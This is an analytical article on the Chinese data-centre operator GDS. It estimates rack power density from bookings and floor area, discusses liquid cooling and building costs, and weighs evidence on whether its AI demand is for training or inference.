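Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat. Fans can easily cool a 5 kW rack, but above 20 kW they need to move so much air that liquid cooling becomes attractive. Pipes carry coolant to metal plates on the chips, and pumps and heat exchangers transfer the heat to the building's water system. The building needs pipework to the racks, leak detection and often stronger floors, but fewer large air-cooling units. Refitting an old hall for liquid cooling is expensive, which gives GDS a reason to put AI customers in new buildings.

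Denser halls can also cost less per kilowatt. Newman said in May that land, concrete and steel cost about the same per square metre as before, so a hall with more power per square metre spreads that cost over more kilowatts. Electrical and mechanical equipment, which makes up about 70% of the total cost, has become cheaper too. Overall, GDS's building cost per kilowatt fell by about 15% over three years.

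GDS doesn't publish the power of its racks, but dividing the power customers have booked by the floor area gives an average density.

| Capacity | Power | Floor area (square metres) | kW per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| All committed space, end of 2025 | About 1,590 MW | 670,106 | 2.4 |
| All 2025 bookings | Over 300 MW | 96,766 | 3.1 |
| The 152 MW order of early 2025 | 152 MW | About 40,000 | 3.8 |
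| Other bookings, January to September 2025 | 88 MW | About 35,000 | 2.5 |
| Construction started in the 15 months to spring 2026 | 400 MW | Over 100,000 | About 4 |

The floor areas for the whole estate and for 2025 bookings come from GDS's filed results for 2025. The estate's power figure of 1.59 GW is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the 210 MW GDS booked in the first quarter of 2026 from its total bookings of 1.8 GW at the end of March. It ignores any capacity customers gave up during the quarter. Rounding in the 1.8 GW figure could move the resulting density by a little under 0.1 kW either way.

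Bookings in 2025 had about 30% more power per square metre than GDS's data centres as a whole. In the first nine months, almost all of the difference came from the 152 MW order. This is consistent with that order making up nearly all of the AI demand GDS reported for the period. Bookings in the second quarter of 2026 also averaged 4 kW per square metre, which suggests that dense halls have since become normal.

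Even that is much less than a hall full of 20 kW racks would need. If a typical older rack draws 5 kW and the estate averages 2.4 kW per square metre, each rack takes up about 2 square metres, including its share of the aisles. At the same spacing, 20 kW racks would need 10 kW per square metre. Customers must be spacing the dense racks further apart, mixing them with ordinary ones, or both.

Any estimate of AI's share of the power depends heavily on how the racks are spaced. In a hall averaging 4 kW per square metre, the 20 kW racks would use half the power if they were spaced like the 5 kW racks, but three-quarters if each took up twice as much floor as a 5 kW rack. Huang's even split between GPUs and CPUs and his forecast that 60–70% of new business would come from AI both fall within that range, so density can't show which is more accurate.

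### How much of it is training?

GDS's managers have changed their emphasis as the company has acquired different kinds of land. In November 2025, when its powered land was around the largest cities, GDS called it suitable "particularly for AI inferencing". Huang also expected Chinese technology companies to continue "massive training", and GDS was looking for sites with cheap power for that work. By March 2026 GDS had a large pipeline of such sites, and Huang called training "still a key driver", reasoning that China was a couple of years behind the US and catching up. He added that inference was increasing demand near the big cities.

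In May Huang said that demand for training and inference was arriving at the same time. In August Edison Lee of Jefferies asked GDS how demand was split between the two, or whether it had "no idea how to split that". Huang gave no figure and said the new markets would host both. His statements are consistent, but GDS has an incentive to predict demand for both because it has both kinds of site to sell.

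A data centre's location is weak evidence of whether a customer uses it for training or inference. Inference that doesn't need a very fast response, such as labelling data or summarising documents in large batches, can run in Inner Mongolia. A customer that wants a training cluster quickly may take a hall near Shanghai because it is ready sooner.

The type of chip also doesn't show whether capacity is used for training, because most GPUs can handle both training and inference. Huang guessed that GPUs would make up slightly more than half of move-in in 2027, which is some evidence of AI demand but little evidence of training. A list of the exact models would be more useful, since some chips are built mainly for inference, but GDS doesn't publish one. Some of the GPUs in its buildings also belong to companies that rent out computing, which Huang said in May that GDS already served indirectly.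 Even these owners may not decide what their chips run.

A large order could be for training or inference, since a company serving hundreds of millions of users needs a lot of inference capacity. The two sites in the 152 MW order, Langfang and Changshu, are more than 900 km apart, so the order was probably not for a single cluster. Customers' plans for gigawatt-scale deployments in a single cluster are stronger evidence of training, because training benefits more than inference from having so many chips in one place. But a customer might also want one large site because it is easier to run, or quicker to get approved, than several smaller ones.

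Huang's remarks allow a rough estimate of training's share. If training is the main workload in the new markets, it accounts for between half and all of the capacity there. That would be a quarter to a half of GDS's total bookings in the first half of 2026, or roughly 120–235 MW. Since AI makes up 60–70% of new business, training in the new markets would account for between just over a third and just over four-fifths of AI bookings. Any training in the established markets would add to that. GDS's description therefore doesn't establish whether most of its AI demand is for training.

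A customer could also change what it uses the capacity for after moving in. Newman said in March that contracts for the new business would run for seven to ten years, mostly ten, which is longer than most AI servers stay in use. A customer could train models in a hall for the first few years, then install new servers and use the hall for inference until the contract ends.
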